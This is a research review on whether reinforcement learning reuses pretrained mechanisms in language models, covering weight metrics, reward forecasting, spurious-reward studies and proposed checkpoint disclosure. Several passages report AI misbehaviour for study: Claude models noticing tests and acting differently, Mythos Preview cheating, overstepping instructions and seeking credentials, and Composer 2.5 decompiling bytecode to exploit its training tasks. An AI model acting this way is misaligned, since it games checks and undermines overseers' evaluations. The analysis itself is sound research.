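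Sparsity can narrow the search for what RL changed. If every weight in an attention head is identical before and after RL, then RL did not rebuild that head, and any change in its output must come from its input. Researchers can use a map of the changed weights to choose which components to ablate first. Mukherjee and colleagues tested a stronger version of this idea by repeating two training runs with every weight frozen except those that had changed. The resulting models scored as well as the originals or better on average, so the original updates to the frozen weights had contributed little.

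Sparsity fails as a basis for extrapolation because it doesn't track mechanisms, falls as RL continues, and depends on settings that developers can change. None of these studies used it to predict the results of a larger run.

### How far the weights move

The most detailed record of distance comes from Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*. They followed two 8-billion-parameter models, Granite-3.3 and Nemotron-H, from step 20 to step 960 of RL. At each checkpoint they calculated

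relative distance = length of the change in the weights / length of the original weights

Most of the weight movement during reinforcement learning came in the first 200 to 400 steps, and then it slowed. In Nemotron-H, the attention weights had covered 80% of their final distance by step 400. Granite's weights moved only about 0.0003 in total, while midtraining had moved them about 580 times as far.

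In the same checkpoints, the share of weights that had changed by more than 1% did not flatten as early. It grew from about 1.5% at step 20 to 5 or 6% by step 960. Scores on several mathematics and coding benchmarks were also still rising late in training. The flattening of the first measure therefore does not establish that RL soon runs out of things to change, or that a run a thousand times longer would end up in nearly the same place.

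Even the growing share is hard to extrapolate, because different curves pass through the same two endpoints. If the share gains a fixed number of percentage points with each tenfold increase in steps, it reaches about 13% after a thousand times more training. If it grows by a fixed proportion instead, it reaches about 56%.

The plateau in distance may have little to do with RL itself. Weights that drift at random move in proportion to the square root of the number of steps, so their distance curve bends even if every step is the same size. A learning rate that falls during training bends it further. These are the shares of the final distance that a simple calculation predicts at step 400 of 960:

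| | Every step in the same direction | Every step in a random direction |
|---|---|---|
| Constant learning rate | 42% | 65% |
| Learning rate falling steadily to zero | 66% | 90% |

The observed 80% lies between the two figures for random steps, so drift and an ordinary schedule could produce most of the plateau without any limit on what RL can change. This doesn't identify the cause, because real training is neither purely random nor perfectly consistent.

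The task set may also cause the plateau. Runwal and colleagues used about 43,000 prompts in one RL mixture and 57,000 in the other. As the model learns to solve more of these prompts on every attempt, the training signal weakens and the remaining steps become more random. A frontier developer who keeps adding harder tasks, as Cursor did for Composer 2.5, might see no plateau.

To separate these causes, a researcher could continue two identical runs well past step 960 at a constant learning rate and introduce an unfamiliar type of task partway through one of them. If the distance starts to climb again only in that run, the task set caused the plateau. If the distance grows with the square root of the number of steps in both runs, it came mostly from drift.

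Even then, distance would not be a measure of mechanisms, and the PRISM runs provide good evidence of this. Runwal and colleagues also applied RL to Granite without midtraining. The distance curve was nearly the same as in the midtrained run (the weights moved 0.0004 compared with 0.0003), and RL changed the same kinds of components in similar proportions. But the model without midtraining finished about 37 points lower in mathematics and stayed near zero on the AIME competition problems.

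In their one measurement from inside the models, Runwal and colleagues compared activations before and after RL using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which equals 1 when two sets of activations have the same geometry. CKA was above 0.998 in all three models tested, which is evidence against a complete reorganisation. However, they averaged the activations over each text, so a mechanism active on only a few tokens would barely affect the score. The texts were encyclopedia articles, web pages and mathematics questions, which may not trigger mechanisms that operate while the model is working through a solution. CKA also ignores rotation, so it can stay near 1 even if a probe trained before RL stops working.

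### Predicting reward

Reward has by far the best forecasting record. Khatri and colleagues fitted the following curve to the results of RL runs, keeping the model and the training data fixed:

reward after compute C = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M / C)ᴮ)

R₀ is the reward before RL and A is the ceiling it approaches during the run. M is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Reward follows a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, when plotted against the logarithm of compute. With B at 1.7, close to the value for the largest run, the model has made 50% of its gain at M, 91% at four times M and 98% at ten times M.

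They measured reward as the average pass rate on 1,000 mathematics problems held out from training, with 16 attempts at each. For their 8-billion-parameter model, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 100,000. For a larger model, Llama-4 Scout, they fitted it to the first 16,000 and extended it to 45,000. Later results closely followed both predictions. Three repeated runs suggested an error of about 0.02 in the estimated ceiling.

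The predicted ceiling depended heavily on the shape of the fitted curve. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the sigmoid predicted a ceiling of 0.645, close to where the run levelled off. A power law, the usual choice for pretraining, predicted a ceiling of 1.0 from the same data, meaning the model would eventually solve everything. Leaving out more of the early data lowered the power law's ceiling to 0.74 but did not change the sigmoid's.

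These successes cover a narrow range. The largest forecast extended the data by a factor of 2.8, but going from a compute ratio of 0.01 to 1 requires a factor of 100. The ratio for the 8-billion-parameter run is also uncertain. It was below 0.01 if the run used the study's standard batch, but Khatri and colleagues mention a batch of 2,048 prompts for their largest run. With that batch, 16 full-length attempts per prompt and 15 trillion tokens of pretraining, the ratio could be as high as 0.3.

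The forecasts also apply only to stable training methods. The study's baseline method became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when too many solutions began to hit the length limit. A smooth curve fitted to the earlier results would not have predicted this. Changing the batch size or the maximum length of solutions changed the ceiling, so a frontier developer with different settings would need to fit a new curve.

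The equation contains only reward and compute, so it cannot show whether mechanisms persist. If RL replaced the mechanism behind each type of problem abruptly, but at a different time for each type, the average over 1,000 problems could still rise smoothly. The curve would look the same if RL reused every old mechanism and made it more reliable. Tigges and colleagues saw a small version of such replacement in pretraining, where attention heads swapped roles while performance stayed stable.

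Predictable reward doesn't even guarantee predictable behaviour on other tests. In runs with small batches, Khatri and colleagues found that scores on separate benchmarks stopped improving early while reward on the held-out problems kept rising. Reward also becomes less informative as it approaches its ceiling. Between ten and a thousand times M, only the last 2% of the gain in reward remains, but RL can keep changing the network.

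### A forecast with invented data

The recovered fraction, the share of RL's gain that a researcher can reproduce with the pre-RL model's own components, is closer to what a forecast needs. Suppose a team measures it in one model at three compute ratios and gets these invented results:

| RL compute ratio | Recovered fraction |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.90 |
| 0.001 | 0.85 |
| 0.01 | 0.80 |

The fraction falls by 0.05 with each tenfold increase in RL. If this continues, two more tenfold increases give

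0.80 − (2 × 0.05) = 0.70

at a ratio of 1. But the decline might start to level off at 0.01. If each further drop is 30% as large as the one before, the next two are 0.015 and 0.0045, and the forecast is about 0.78. Both curves go through all three points, and the first implies five times as much further decline as the second.

Suppose each measurement has a standard error of 0.05. The straight-line forecast of 0.70 then has a standard error of about 0.11 and a 95% confidence interval from 0.48 to 0.92. The interval includes 0.78 and also 0.90, the value at the smallest ratio, so we can't tell from these data which of the two curves is right or whether the fraction is falling at all.

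A fourth measurement at a ratio of 0.1, with the same error of 0.05, would reduce the standard error of the straight-line forecast from 0.11 to 0.06. Halving the error of all three original measurements would have about the same effect, but it would take roughly four times as much data at each ratio. The new point would still not settle the shape of the curve, because the two forecasts at 0.1 are 0.75 and 0.785, and telling them apart requires an error closer to 0.01.

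Extrapolating either curve cannot predict a break in the trend. Suppose that at a ratio of 0.2 the model begins to succeed at a type of task for which its pretrained mechanisms are useless, and RL creates a new one. The recovered fraction might fall to 0.30 by a ratio of 1, even though every earlier measurement had followed the line. Something like this is plausible, since the joined steps in the symbol-rewriting experiment by Abdulsalam and colleagues did not begin to spread until well into RL.

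Better curve-fitting can't solve this, but the team can look for warning signs. It should report the fraction separately for each type of task, because a break on one type may hardly affect the average at first. It should track tasks that the model almost never solves and examine the network when their success rate starts to rise. It should also publish the number of points recovered. If steering recovers 18 of 20 points early in the run and 20 of 25 later, the fraction falls from 0.90 to 0.80 even though the old mechanisms can account for two more points than before.

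### Ranking the candidates

The table ranks the trends by how much evidence they could eventually provide about persistence at frontier scale. It adds feature turnover, in which other features replace some of the active ones during RL.

| Rank | Trend | Tracks mechanisms? | Range covered so far | Is the cause known? | Has it predicted a larger run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recovered fraction, with matching ablations | Yes | Two budgets in one small model | No | No |
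| 2 | Feature turnover | Partly | Single small runs | No | No |
| 3 | Reward | No | 1,500 to 100,000 GPU-hours in one run | Partly | Yes, by a factor of up to 2.8 |
| 4 | Weight distance | No | Steps 20 to 960 | No; drift, schedule and tasks are all candidates | No |
| 5 | Weight sparsity | No | Many runs with different settings | Largely: rounding and small learning rates | No |

The recovered fraction ranks first, even though it has almost no track record, because more experiments can fix its weaknesses. A team could measure it at ratios from 0.0001 to 0.01, publish a forecast for 0.1 and then test that forecast. Reward and weight distance rank lower because they don't measure mechanisms, and more data wouldn't change that.

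Feature turnover is measured inside the network, but poor matching between dictionaries can look like turnover, and a feature can change without affecting the model's answers. Turnover would be a better candidate for extrapolation if researchers showed that it rises and falls with ablation results.

Reward is third because forecasting it helps with planning. A team can use a good forecast to estimate RL's likely gain at each ratio, and therefore how precisely it can measure the recovered fraction there. A sudden departure from the forecast is also a good reason to save extra checkpoints.

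Weight distance ranks above sparsity only because it's less sensitive to the number format. If a laboratory reports either as evidence that pretrained mechanisms survived a large run, the first things to ask for are the learning-rate schedule and the precision of the stored weights.

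## Why open-weight models may mislead

Even a trend that passed all four tests would have to come from open-weight models, because outsiders can seldom examine any others. These models differ from frontier models in how much RL they had, what they learned before it, which tasks they were trained on and which settings their developers chose. Most of these differences make reuse of pretrained mechanisms look more common than it may be in frontier runs, but some make it look less common.

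### Runs that end early

A small RL budget may cover only the early phase of training, when much of the gain comes from better formatting. The starting model can usually format answers already, so a study of this phase will tend to find that RL reuses existing mechanisms.

A poor prompt can have the same effect. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics, did much worse on MATH-500 with the official chat template than without it. RL with the template mostly brought the model up to the score it already reached without one. If a study used the lower score as its baseline, this would look like a gain from RL, and steering might recover most of it. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that an RL-trained model should at least beat its starting model with ordinary prompting, such as a few worked examples.

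A study can also measure the later phase of RL separately. *Olmo 3* reports an RL run started directly from its 7-billion-parameter base model, in which AIME scores rose steeply for a couple of hundred steps and then slowly. Calculating the recovered fraction only for the later gain would exclude most of the gain from formatting.

### Distilled models mistaken for RL models

Many open reasoning models learned to reason through distillation, which is SFT on another model's solutions. Such a model may write long solutions and correct its own mistakes without having been trained with RL itself.

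Mistaking a distilled model for an RL model biases a study towards concluding that RL created new mechanisms, because SFT on another model's outputs tends to change a model more than RL does. For example, the hybrids of Venhoff and colleagues recovered far less of the gap for distilled models than for RL models.

Starting an RL run from a distilled model creates the opposite bias. The model may already have learned a backtracking mechanism by imitating an RL-trained teacher. If the mechanism survives the new run, that shows it existed before the run, but not that it came from pretraining.

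The model card, the description that developers publish with the weights, usually contains enough information to tell:

- "Distill" in the name, or training data that consists of another model's reasoning, means that the model went through SFT on that reasoning.
- An RL stage of the model's own should come with an algorithm, a source of reward and ideally a number of steps. An account of the teacher's RL doesn't count.
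- The parent model listed on the card may be a base model, an instruction-tuned model or another distilled model. Its card needs the same check.

If the card mentions neither RL nor the source of the training data, the researcher should treat the model's history as unknown.

Some models were trained both with RL and on another model's outputs. Olmo 3 Instruct's SFT data, for example, included about 6,600 web-search sessions by an agent running GPT-5. A search mechanism found in this model before RL could therefore come from imitating GPT-5 rather than from pretraining.

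### Worked solutions in midtraining

Imitation can begin even before post-training. The Olmo 3 developers deliberately put thinking traces into the 100 billion tokens of midtraining. When they ran RL on two early midtrained models, the one with too little reasoning data did not learn to write longer solutions, and it did not backtrack or check its answers.

Researchers often treat a midtrained model as the base model. They may then call a mechanism pretrained when the model learned it during midtraining, from solutions written by an RL-trained model. This biases the study towards finding that RL reuses pretrained mechanisms. Researchers can check for this by looking for the mechanism in a checkpoint from before midtraining and, where the training data are public, by searching them for reasoning traces.

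Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, show how quickly midtraining can change a model's response to RL. They applied RL to successive checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, either rewarding correct answers or giving rewards at random, and tested them on synthetic arithmetic problems. At the end of pretraining, the model solved 2.5% of the problems. Rewarding correct answers added 79.5 percentage points on average, and random rewards added 4.3. After only 5 billion tokens of midtraining, random rewards added 26.8 points.

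The effect varied across runs and checkpoints. Four of the eight runs from that checkpoint reached between 59% and 77.5%, and the average gain from random rewards exceeded 10 points at only three of the twelve midtraining checkpoints. Still, the midtrained checkpoint would have given a study a very different starting point from the checkpoint 5 billion tokens earlier.

### The spurious-reward experiments

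*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced the idea of training on random rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps under several kinds of reward, some useless or wrong. Before RL, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The starting model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
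| The correct answer, with only one training problem | 26.0 |
| A wrong answer that the starting model often gave | 24.1 |
| Chance, with a 50% probability for every response | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Random rewards contain no information about which answers are correct, so most of the improvement must have come from abilities the model already had. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the model, rewards other than the one for correct answers changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse when trained with spurious rewards.

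Shao and colleagues traced part of the effect to a habit of writing solutions as Python code, which the model could not run. Before RL, 65% of its answers contained code. Those answers were correct 60.9% of the time, and the rest 28.0%. Spurious rewards raised the share with code to 90% or more. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, a rise from 65% to 90% would have added

0.25 × (60.9 − 28.0) ≈ 8.2 percentage points

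and using code every time would have added 11.5. The switch to code therefore accounts for at most about half of the 21.4-point gain.

Researchers still disagree about the cause. In a February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping. With a clip range of 0.2, one update can raise a common token's probability from 0.50 to 0.60, but a rare token's only from 0.010 to 0.012, so behaviors that are already common can increase more.

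Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this. In their runs on the same model, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and the model often improved when they turned clipping off. They argue that random rewards do less damage to a strong model because more of its attempts are correct. However, in their equations the expected learning signal from random rewards is zero, whatever the model's strength. Their argument is therefore a better explanation of why a strong model might avoid harm than of why it improves.

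Wu, Zhang and colleagues blame contamination, meaning that the test problems were in the training data. When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a newer benchmark, both rates were zero. When they trained and tested Qwen on freshly generated arithmetic, only correct rewards gave steady gains.

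Contamination can't be the whole explanation, because Mao and colleagues also generated their own problems and still saw gains from random rewards. In another experiment, they replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem. Accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs, though picking the best run requires knowing the correct answers. When they removed the instruction too, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The model could not have learned arithmetic from meaningless questions, so RL must have made it use existing skills more reliably.

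More recent evidence doesn't settle the matter. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B improved substantially when RL rewarded incorrect answers, and showed weaker signs of memorised answers than Qwen2.5-Math-7B did. The Olmo 3 developers found no gain from random rewards and took this as evidence that their test data were clean. The erratic results with OLMo-2 seem to weaken that inference. *Checking the Checkers*, a review from October 2026, describes the question as open.

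Whatever its cause, the bias favours findings of reuse, and it affects much of the literature. At least five of the seven studies in the table of checkpoint studies used Qwen models. A researcher can check for the bias by repeating the RL run with random rewards, using several seeds, more than one model family and problems written after the model's release. In the original experiment, this control would have shown that only 7.7 of the 29.1 points depended on knowing the correct answers, and those 7.7 points are the ones that a mechanistic account should explain.

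Any test for contamination should come before RL. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model deliberately contaminated through SFT. One detection method scored 91.49% before RL, where guessing would score 50%, but did little better than guessing after 280 steps of RL.

### Short mathematics problems

Most published studies train models on mathematics problems that can be solved in one response. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes RL in which the model instead edits files, runs commands and searches the web. When a task outgrows its context window, the model summarises its progress and continues from the summary. The final reward applies to everything the model wrote during the task, including the summaries.

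Testing on mathematics probably biases results towards finding that RL reuses pretrained mechanisms. Pretraining text contains many worked solutions but few examples of writing notes to oneself before losing the rest of the conversation, so RL on long tasks may have to build more new mechanisms.

Cursor concludes from Composer 2's training that RL did more than reweight a fixed set of solutions. If RL only made a model choose its best existing solutions more often, average performance should rise while the best result from several attempts stayed flat. In Composer 2, both rose throughout training.

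A higher success rate over sixteen attempts after RL is weak evidence of new mechanisms. Suppose the starting model finds a solution in 1% of attempts. Sixteen attempts will include it about 15% of the time. If RL raises the rate to 10%, they will include it about 81% of the time, even though the starting model could already find it. A better test would be to train two copies of one model with equal RL compute, one on short mathematics and the other on long tasks with tools, and compare their recovered fractions. Summarising would be a good behaviour to examine in the second copy.

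### Settings that hold the model in place

Some common RL settings limit how far the model can move, which again favours reuse. The clearest case is a KL penalty. In its simplest form, training maximises

reward − β × KL divergence from the starting model

When RL uses a KL penalty with coefficient β and a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the best policy multiplies the starting model's odds of success by e^(1/β). At β = 0.1, the multiplier is about 22,000, so a solution that the starting model finds once in a million attempts can reach a probability of only about 2%. More RL compute can't raise this limit. Khatri and colleagues describe running without a KL penalty as the norm at large scale, but Cursor used one for Composer 2, so not all frontier runs omit it.

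Clipping matters less over a long run, because it limits each update, not the whole run. If every update raised a token's probability by 20%, it would go from 0.1% to more than 50% in 35 updates.

Low learning rates make a model change more slowly during training, but frontier developers may need them too. Miahi and Belilovsky found that rates above about 0.000005 destabilised their runs. The number of training steps is probably a more important difference between open-weight and frontier runs.

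Researchers use low-rank adapters to save memory, but these adapters restrict how training can change each weight matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 adapter trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, and the change it makes depends on only 16 directions in the input. That is enough for a new trigger but may be too little for a complex new circuit. Mao and colleagues used adapters in at least one experiment, while Cursor updated all the weights.

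A study can test for these effects by repeating a run with full updates and no KL penalty. If the recovered fraction drops, the original settings were preserving the old mechanisms.

### Missing checkpoints

Open-weight models trained with heavier RL are usually released without checkpoints from the RL run, so researchers have to compare the finished model with whatever earlier version is public. If other training stages came in between, their effects can be mistaken for effects of RL, which biases the comparison towards finding that RL created new mechanisms.

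The model that RL started from is sometimes not public. *Olmo 3* notes that Qwen3-32B has no public base model. Cursor built Composer 2 from the open model Kimi K2.5, but continued its pretraining on code and added a short SFT stage, so RL did not start from the public version. Checkpoints of Beam's released model would not show its main RL run, because that run trained a separate expert.

Olmo 3 (December 2025) is the clearest exception because its developers released intermediate checkpoints. The chess researchers also released their models, which are much smaller. For any other release, researchers should look for a checkpoint from just before RL and at least one from partway through.

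### Why small runs may still be informative

The best argument for extrapolating from open models is that on-policy RL, which trains a model on its own attempts, may favour small changes at any scale. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) argues that among the many ways to solve a new task, RL tends to find one close to the original model in KL divergence. RL can only reinforce what the model already produces, so behaviour shifts gradually, whereas supervised fine-tuning can pull the model towards any solution in the training data.

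One study compared RL with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robotics model on picking up objects. None of the RL runs had a KL penalty. At similar accuracy on the new task, the RL models kept nearly all their earlier abilities, while the SFT models lost much more.

To find out why, Shenfeld and colleagues used a small image classifier that they could train to convergence. KL divergence on the new task predicted forgetting under both SFT and RL, with an R² of 0.96 (1 is a perfect fit). They then worked out which correct labels would move the classifier least. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL, which suggests that how far training moves the model matters more than the algorithm.

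R² was only 0.71 for the language models. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites 0.96 in its summary of the work, but that figure comes from the image classifier.

Cursor found some evidence that the dependence on earlier training extends to larger models and coding tasks. More continued pretraining on code lowered the prediction loss of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, and versions with lower loss reached higher reward after the same RL run. The chess models showed the same relationship.

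Even the closest solution may be far from the original model. If a model solves a problem with probability p and RL makes it succeed every time, the smallest possible KL divergence from the original model is −ln(p). That is 0.7 for a problem the model already solves half the time and 13.8 for one it solves once in a million attempts. Frontier developers also keep adding harder tasks, and many small changes to the model can add up to a large one.

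The argument in RL's Razor also concerns outputs. A model's behaviour could stay close to the original even if a different circuit came to produce it, as happened when attention heads swapped roles during pretraining. RL's Razor therefore gives a reason to expect old abilities to survive, but only indirect evidence that old mechanisms produce the new abilities.

### Which results deserve the most weight

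If a pretrained mechanism fails to persist in a small run, that should count as stronger evidence than if it persists. One clear failure disproves the claim that RL never replaces a working pretrained mechanism. Conditions in small runs mostly favour reuse, so persistence shows only that replacement did not happen under those conditions.

To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose a small study has a 90% chance of finding persistence if pretrained mechanisms persist at frontier scale, and a 70% chance if they don't, because short runs on easy problems rarely disturb those mechanisms. Finding persistence then multiplies the odds that they persist at frontier scale by 0.9 / 0.7, or about 1.3. Not finding it multiplies those odds by 0.1 / 0.3, or a third.

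This applies only to genuine failures. The researcher must show that the mechanism worked before RL, that the model had enough pretraining to be comparable with larger ones, and that RL caused the loss, rather than SFT or distillation. The run must also have been stable. When Chen and colleagues trained a distilled Llama model without clipping, its accuracy rose from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps and then fell sharply as the updates grew out of control. A mechanism that disappears in such a collapse has been damaged, so its loss is little evidence of what a successful run would do.

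Nabi's turned direction does not yet meet this standard, given the doubts about its starting weights and its causal role.

Evidence that pretrained mechanisms persist deserves more weight when the training conditions made persistence less likely. The most persuasive evidence would be an RL model that still depended on mechanisms from a checkpoint from before midtraining, even after a long run on tasks with tools, with full updates and no KL penalty.

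## What access to laboratory runs would add

Only AI companies have RL runs that long on such varied tasks, so what outsiders can learn depends on the access the companies allow. The table matches five levels of access to the four senses of persistence: stable weights, stable feature directions, circuits that keep their old function, and new behaviour that uses old components.

| Access | What a researcher can do | Senses of persistence it can test |
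|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Sample text and, if the company allows it, see token probabilities | None |
| Activations | Read the model's activations through an interface, and perhaps edit them | Directions, if the researcher has probes from before RL |
| Final weights | Ablate, steer and trace circuits in the RL model | Directions and old circuits, if someone has already described them in the pre-RL model |
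| Checkpoint series | Run the same experiments before, during and after RL | All four |
| Training logs and data | Calculate the RL compute ratio, replay parts of the run and search the data | None alone, but they help to show which training stage caused a change |

Outputs can reveal changes that ordinary sampling would miss. For Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, researchers exaggerated the difference between the finished model and an earlier checkpoint. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and they sampled from

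amplified score = final score + α × (final score − earlier score)

If the final model scores a token at 2 and the earlier one scores it at 1, the amplified score at α = 1 is 3. In scenarios designed to tempt the model into misbehaving, amplification made the model say sooner and more often that the scenario was a test. The method is good at finding behaviours that training has made slightly more likely, but it can't show which components produce them.

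Training data can explain changes that internal analysis can't. When Anthropic studied misbehaviour in Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), its researchers struggled to trace changes during post-training to particular features. In some cases, a simple text search of the training data found examples that had reinforced very similar behaviour.

### What Olmo 3 opens up

Olmo 3 offers nearly all of this access. The Allen Institute released data, code, weights and checkpoints from every stage of training, a package it calls the model flow (*Olmo 3*).

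Four of the checkpoint series, called RL-Zero, track the 7-billion-parameter base model as RL is applied directly to it. They cover mathematics, code, instruction following and general chat. Because all four start from the same weights, a researcher can test whether RL on code strengthens the same features as RL on mathematics. The Think models go through SFT and preference tuning before RL. Comparing them with RL-Zero can help separate RL's effects from those of the earlier stages, although the RL data also differ.

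Olmo 3 can't show what happens when RL compute is large relative to pretraining compute. Even the 21-day extension of the 32-billion-parameter run probably used only about 0.5% as much compute as pretraining. The extension's largest reported gain was more than 20 points on IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, while the gain on AIME was a little over 5 points. A study of whether pretrained mechanisms persist through the extension should report the two benchmarks separately, because following instructions about form may require fewer new mechanisms than solving harder mathematics problems.

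An outside team could continue an RL-Zero run, since the code and data are public. For a 7-billion-parameter model pretrained on about 6 trillion tokens, using as much compute for RL as for pretraining would take about 710,000 H100-hours at 10% utilisation, or $1.4 million at $2 an hour. At 1% utilisation, which is closer to what the Olmo team measured during generation, it would cost $14 million. A national research programme could afford that, but the result would come from a small model trained on shorter and less varied tasks than a frontier developer uses.

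### What Anthropic has published from inside its runs

Between September 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic published four system cards (the safety reports it releases with its models) that compare features at different points in training. This record is incomplete, because Anthropic has released newer models since, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other developers may have made their own comparisons.

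The series begins with Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose safety evaluation was the first to include tests from mechanistic interpretability, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5*. Anthropic trained one sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the middle layer of a checkpoint from partway through post-training. The SAE worked about equally well on other checkpoints, which suggests that the representation did not rotate much between them. Anthropic then compared an early post-training checkpoint with the final model on eight sets of text.

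On text resembling the pretraining data, the features barely changed. In the scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave, several of the ten features that grew the most were about fake or fictional content. For one set of scenarios, the researchers measured the features only on the prompts, so the growth there could not have come from the model's own remarks about being tested.

They also tested whether the features affected behaviour. In 100 of these scenarios, the final model took no harmful actions, and it remarked on the test more than 80% of the time. Suppressing directions linked to this suspicion raised the rate of harmful actions to 8–9% at most, and usually to 5% or less. Suppressing ten random features at the same strength produced no harmful actions.

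These features seem to be reused from pretraining. They look like ordinary pretraining concepts, such as fraud, fiction and placeholder text, and post-training seems to have made them more active in new situations. But the comparison starts after post-training had begun, so it can't establish that the base model had them. An SAE trained partway through may also miss features that formed later. Suspicion of tests would be a good behaviour to track from the base model onward, especially since Anthropic found that tests and real use could largely be told apart from the internal representations of a later model, Claude Sonnet 5.

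Anthropic repeated the analysis on several checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025). One feature, which promotes the words "loyal" and "faithful", grew substantially early in post-training. It fired on tool calls, formatting, seemingly random image tokens and parts of the sentence where the model introduces itself. This could be an old feature with new triggers, or a new feature that the SAE represented with an old entry. It would help to distinguish the two if researchers checked whether the same direction fires on text about loyalty in the base model, and what steering with it does there.

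Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes similar comparisons. Features for uncertainty and factual accuracy grew on tasks that test honesty, while features for science-fiction AIs shrank on scenarios about AI misbehaviour.

Anthropic compared Claude Mythos Preview with its pretrained base model. When both models processed the same text, activations along directions for emotions were mostly similar, but activations along directions for traits such as caution and perfectionism were stronger in the final model.

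The researchers also took transcripts in which the post-trained model misbehaved, cut them off just before the bad action and let each model continue. Many of the behaviours already occurred in the base model. Cheating on tasks and overstepping instructions became more common after post-training, while deception and destructive actions became slightly less common. Anthropic cautions that the base model may have been continuing misbehaviour already in the text. The token-borrowing experiment by Zhang, Lu and colleagues had a similar weakness, because the RL model also supplied part of the text.

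The effects of individual features often changed during post-training, which is the most important finding for persistence. The researchers also found no clear correlation between a feature's effect on behaviour and the change in its activation. A study that measured only drift could therefore miss a feature that fires as often as before but now does something different. Ward and colleagues saw a small-scale example in the backtracking direction, which caused backtracking after fine-tuning but not in the base model.

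The effect of steering depends on its strength in these models too. Moderately amplifying a feature for unsafe code made Mythos Preview less likely to search for login credentials, because it refused the task more often. In other settings, moderate steering increased misbehaviour and stronger steering reduced it. A recovered fraction measured at only one strength could therefore be badly wrong.

These comparisons show that a developer can run much of the necessary analysis on frontier models, but they fall well short of a persistence study. None gives the amount of RL between checkpoints, so they can't be placed on a scale of RL compute ratios. The comparison with the base model mixes the effects of RL with those of every other stage of post-training. Anthropic mostly describes features that its researchers found notable, without measuring how much of any gain from RL the old features account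 for.

### Composer as a partial test case

Cursor's coding models are a different case because their starting weights are public. Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 both began as Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them on each token. Cursor has not released the RL-trained weights, but it has both sets of weights and could run the comparison on its own.

Comparing Kimi K2.5 directly with Composer 2 would not isolate the effect of RL, because Cursor continued the model's pretraining and added a short SFT stage before RL. Moonshot may also have applied RL before releasing Kimi K2.5, in which case the public weights are not a pre-RL checkpoint.

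An example with invented scores shows how much this could matter. Suppose Kimi K2.5 solves 40% of a set of coding tasks, the checkpoint after SFT solves 55%, and Composer solves 70%. Steering Kimi raises its score to 52%, while steering the post-SFT checkpoint raises its score to 67%:

- from Kimi K2.5: (52 − 40) / (70 − 40) = 0.40
- from the post-SFT checkpoint: (67 − 55) / (70 − 55) = 0.80

The first figure suggests that RL created many of the mechanisms the model uses, while the second suggests that RL mostly reused mechanisms already present when RL began, some of which may have come from the extra pretraining or SFT. Only the second figure answers the question about RL. Cursor alone has the checkpoint needed to calculate it.

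Cursor could also run the same protocol on both Composer models to see whether reuse of pretrained mechanisms falls with more training. Any difference could also come from the distillation loss and harder tasks in Composer 2.5's RL.

Cursor reports that Composer 2.5 learned during RL to exploit flaws in its training tasks. In one case, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a programming interface it was supposed to work out for itself. Researchers could check whether the post-SFT checkpoint ever does this, and whether steering the checkpoint with its own features makes it do so more often.

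This opportunity may not last, because Cursor and SpaceXAI are training a much larger model from scratch. Its weights from before reinforcement learning will be private unless the companies release them.

### A disclosure that keeps the weights private

A company could provide strong evidence without releasing any weights. The minimum is ten checkpoints, spaced here for a run that ends at an RL compute ratio of 1:

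| Checkpoint | Point in training | Use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | After pretraining, before midtraining | Shows which mechanisms predate the worked solutions in midtraining |
| 2 | After midtraining | Shows what midtraining added |
| 3 | After SFT and any preference tuning, immediately before RL | Provides the baseline for the recovered fraction |
| 4–10 | RL compute ratios of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 1 | Shows the trend, starting in the range that open models cover |

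The disclosure would then work like this:

1. When the company saves a checkpoint, it computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and gives the hash to an outside evaluator.
2. Before the company analyses the RL checkpoints, the evaluator publishes the tasks, the permitted interventions and the thresholds for each claim.
3. The company runs the protocol on all ten checkpoints. For each type of task, it reports the recovered fraction, the effects of ablating old and new features, the KL divergence and the rate at which the method finds planted mechanisms.
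4. The company publishes the RL compute ratio and the token counts behind it.
5. The evaluator picks a random sample of the results and reruns them on the company's machines.

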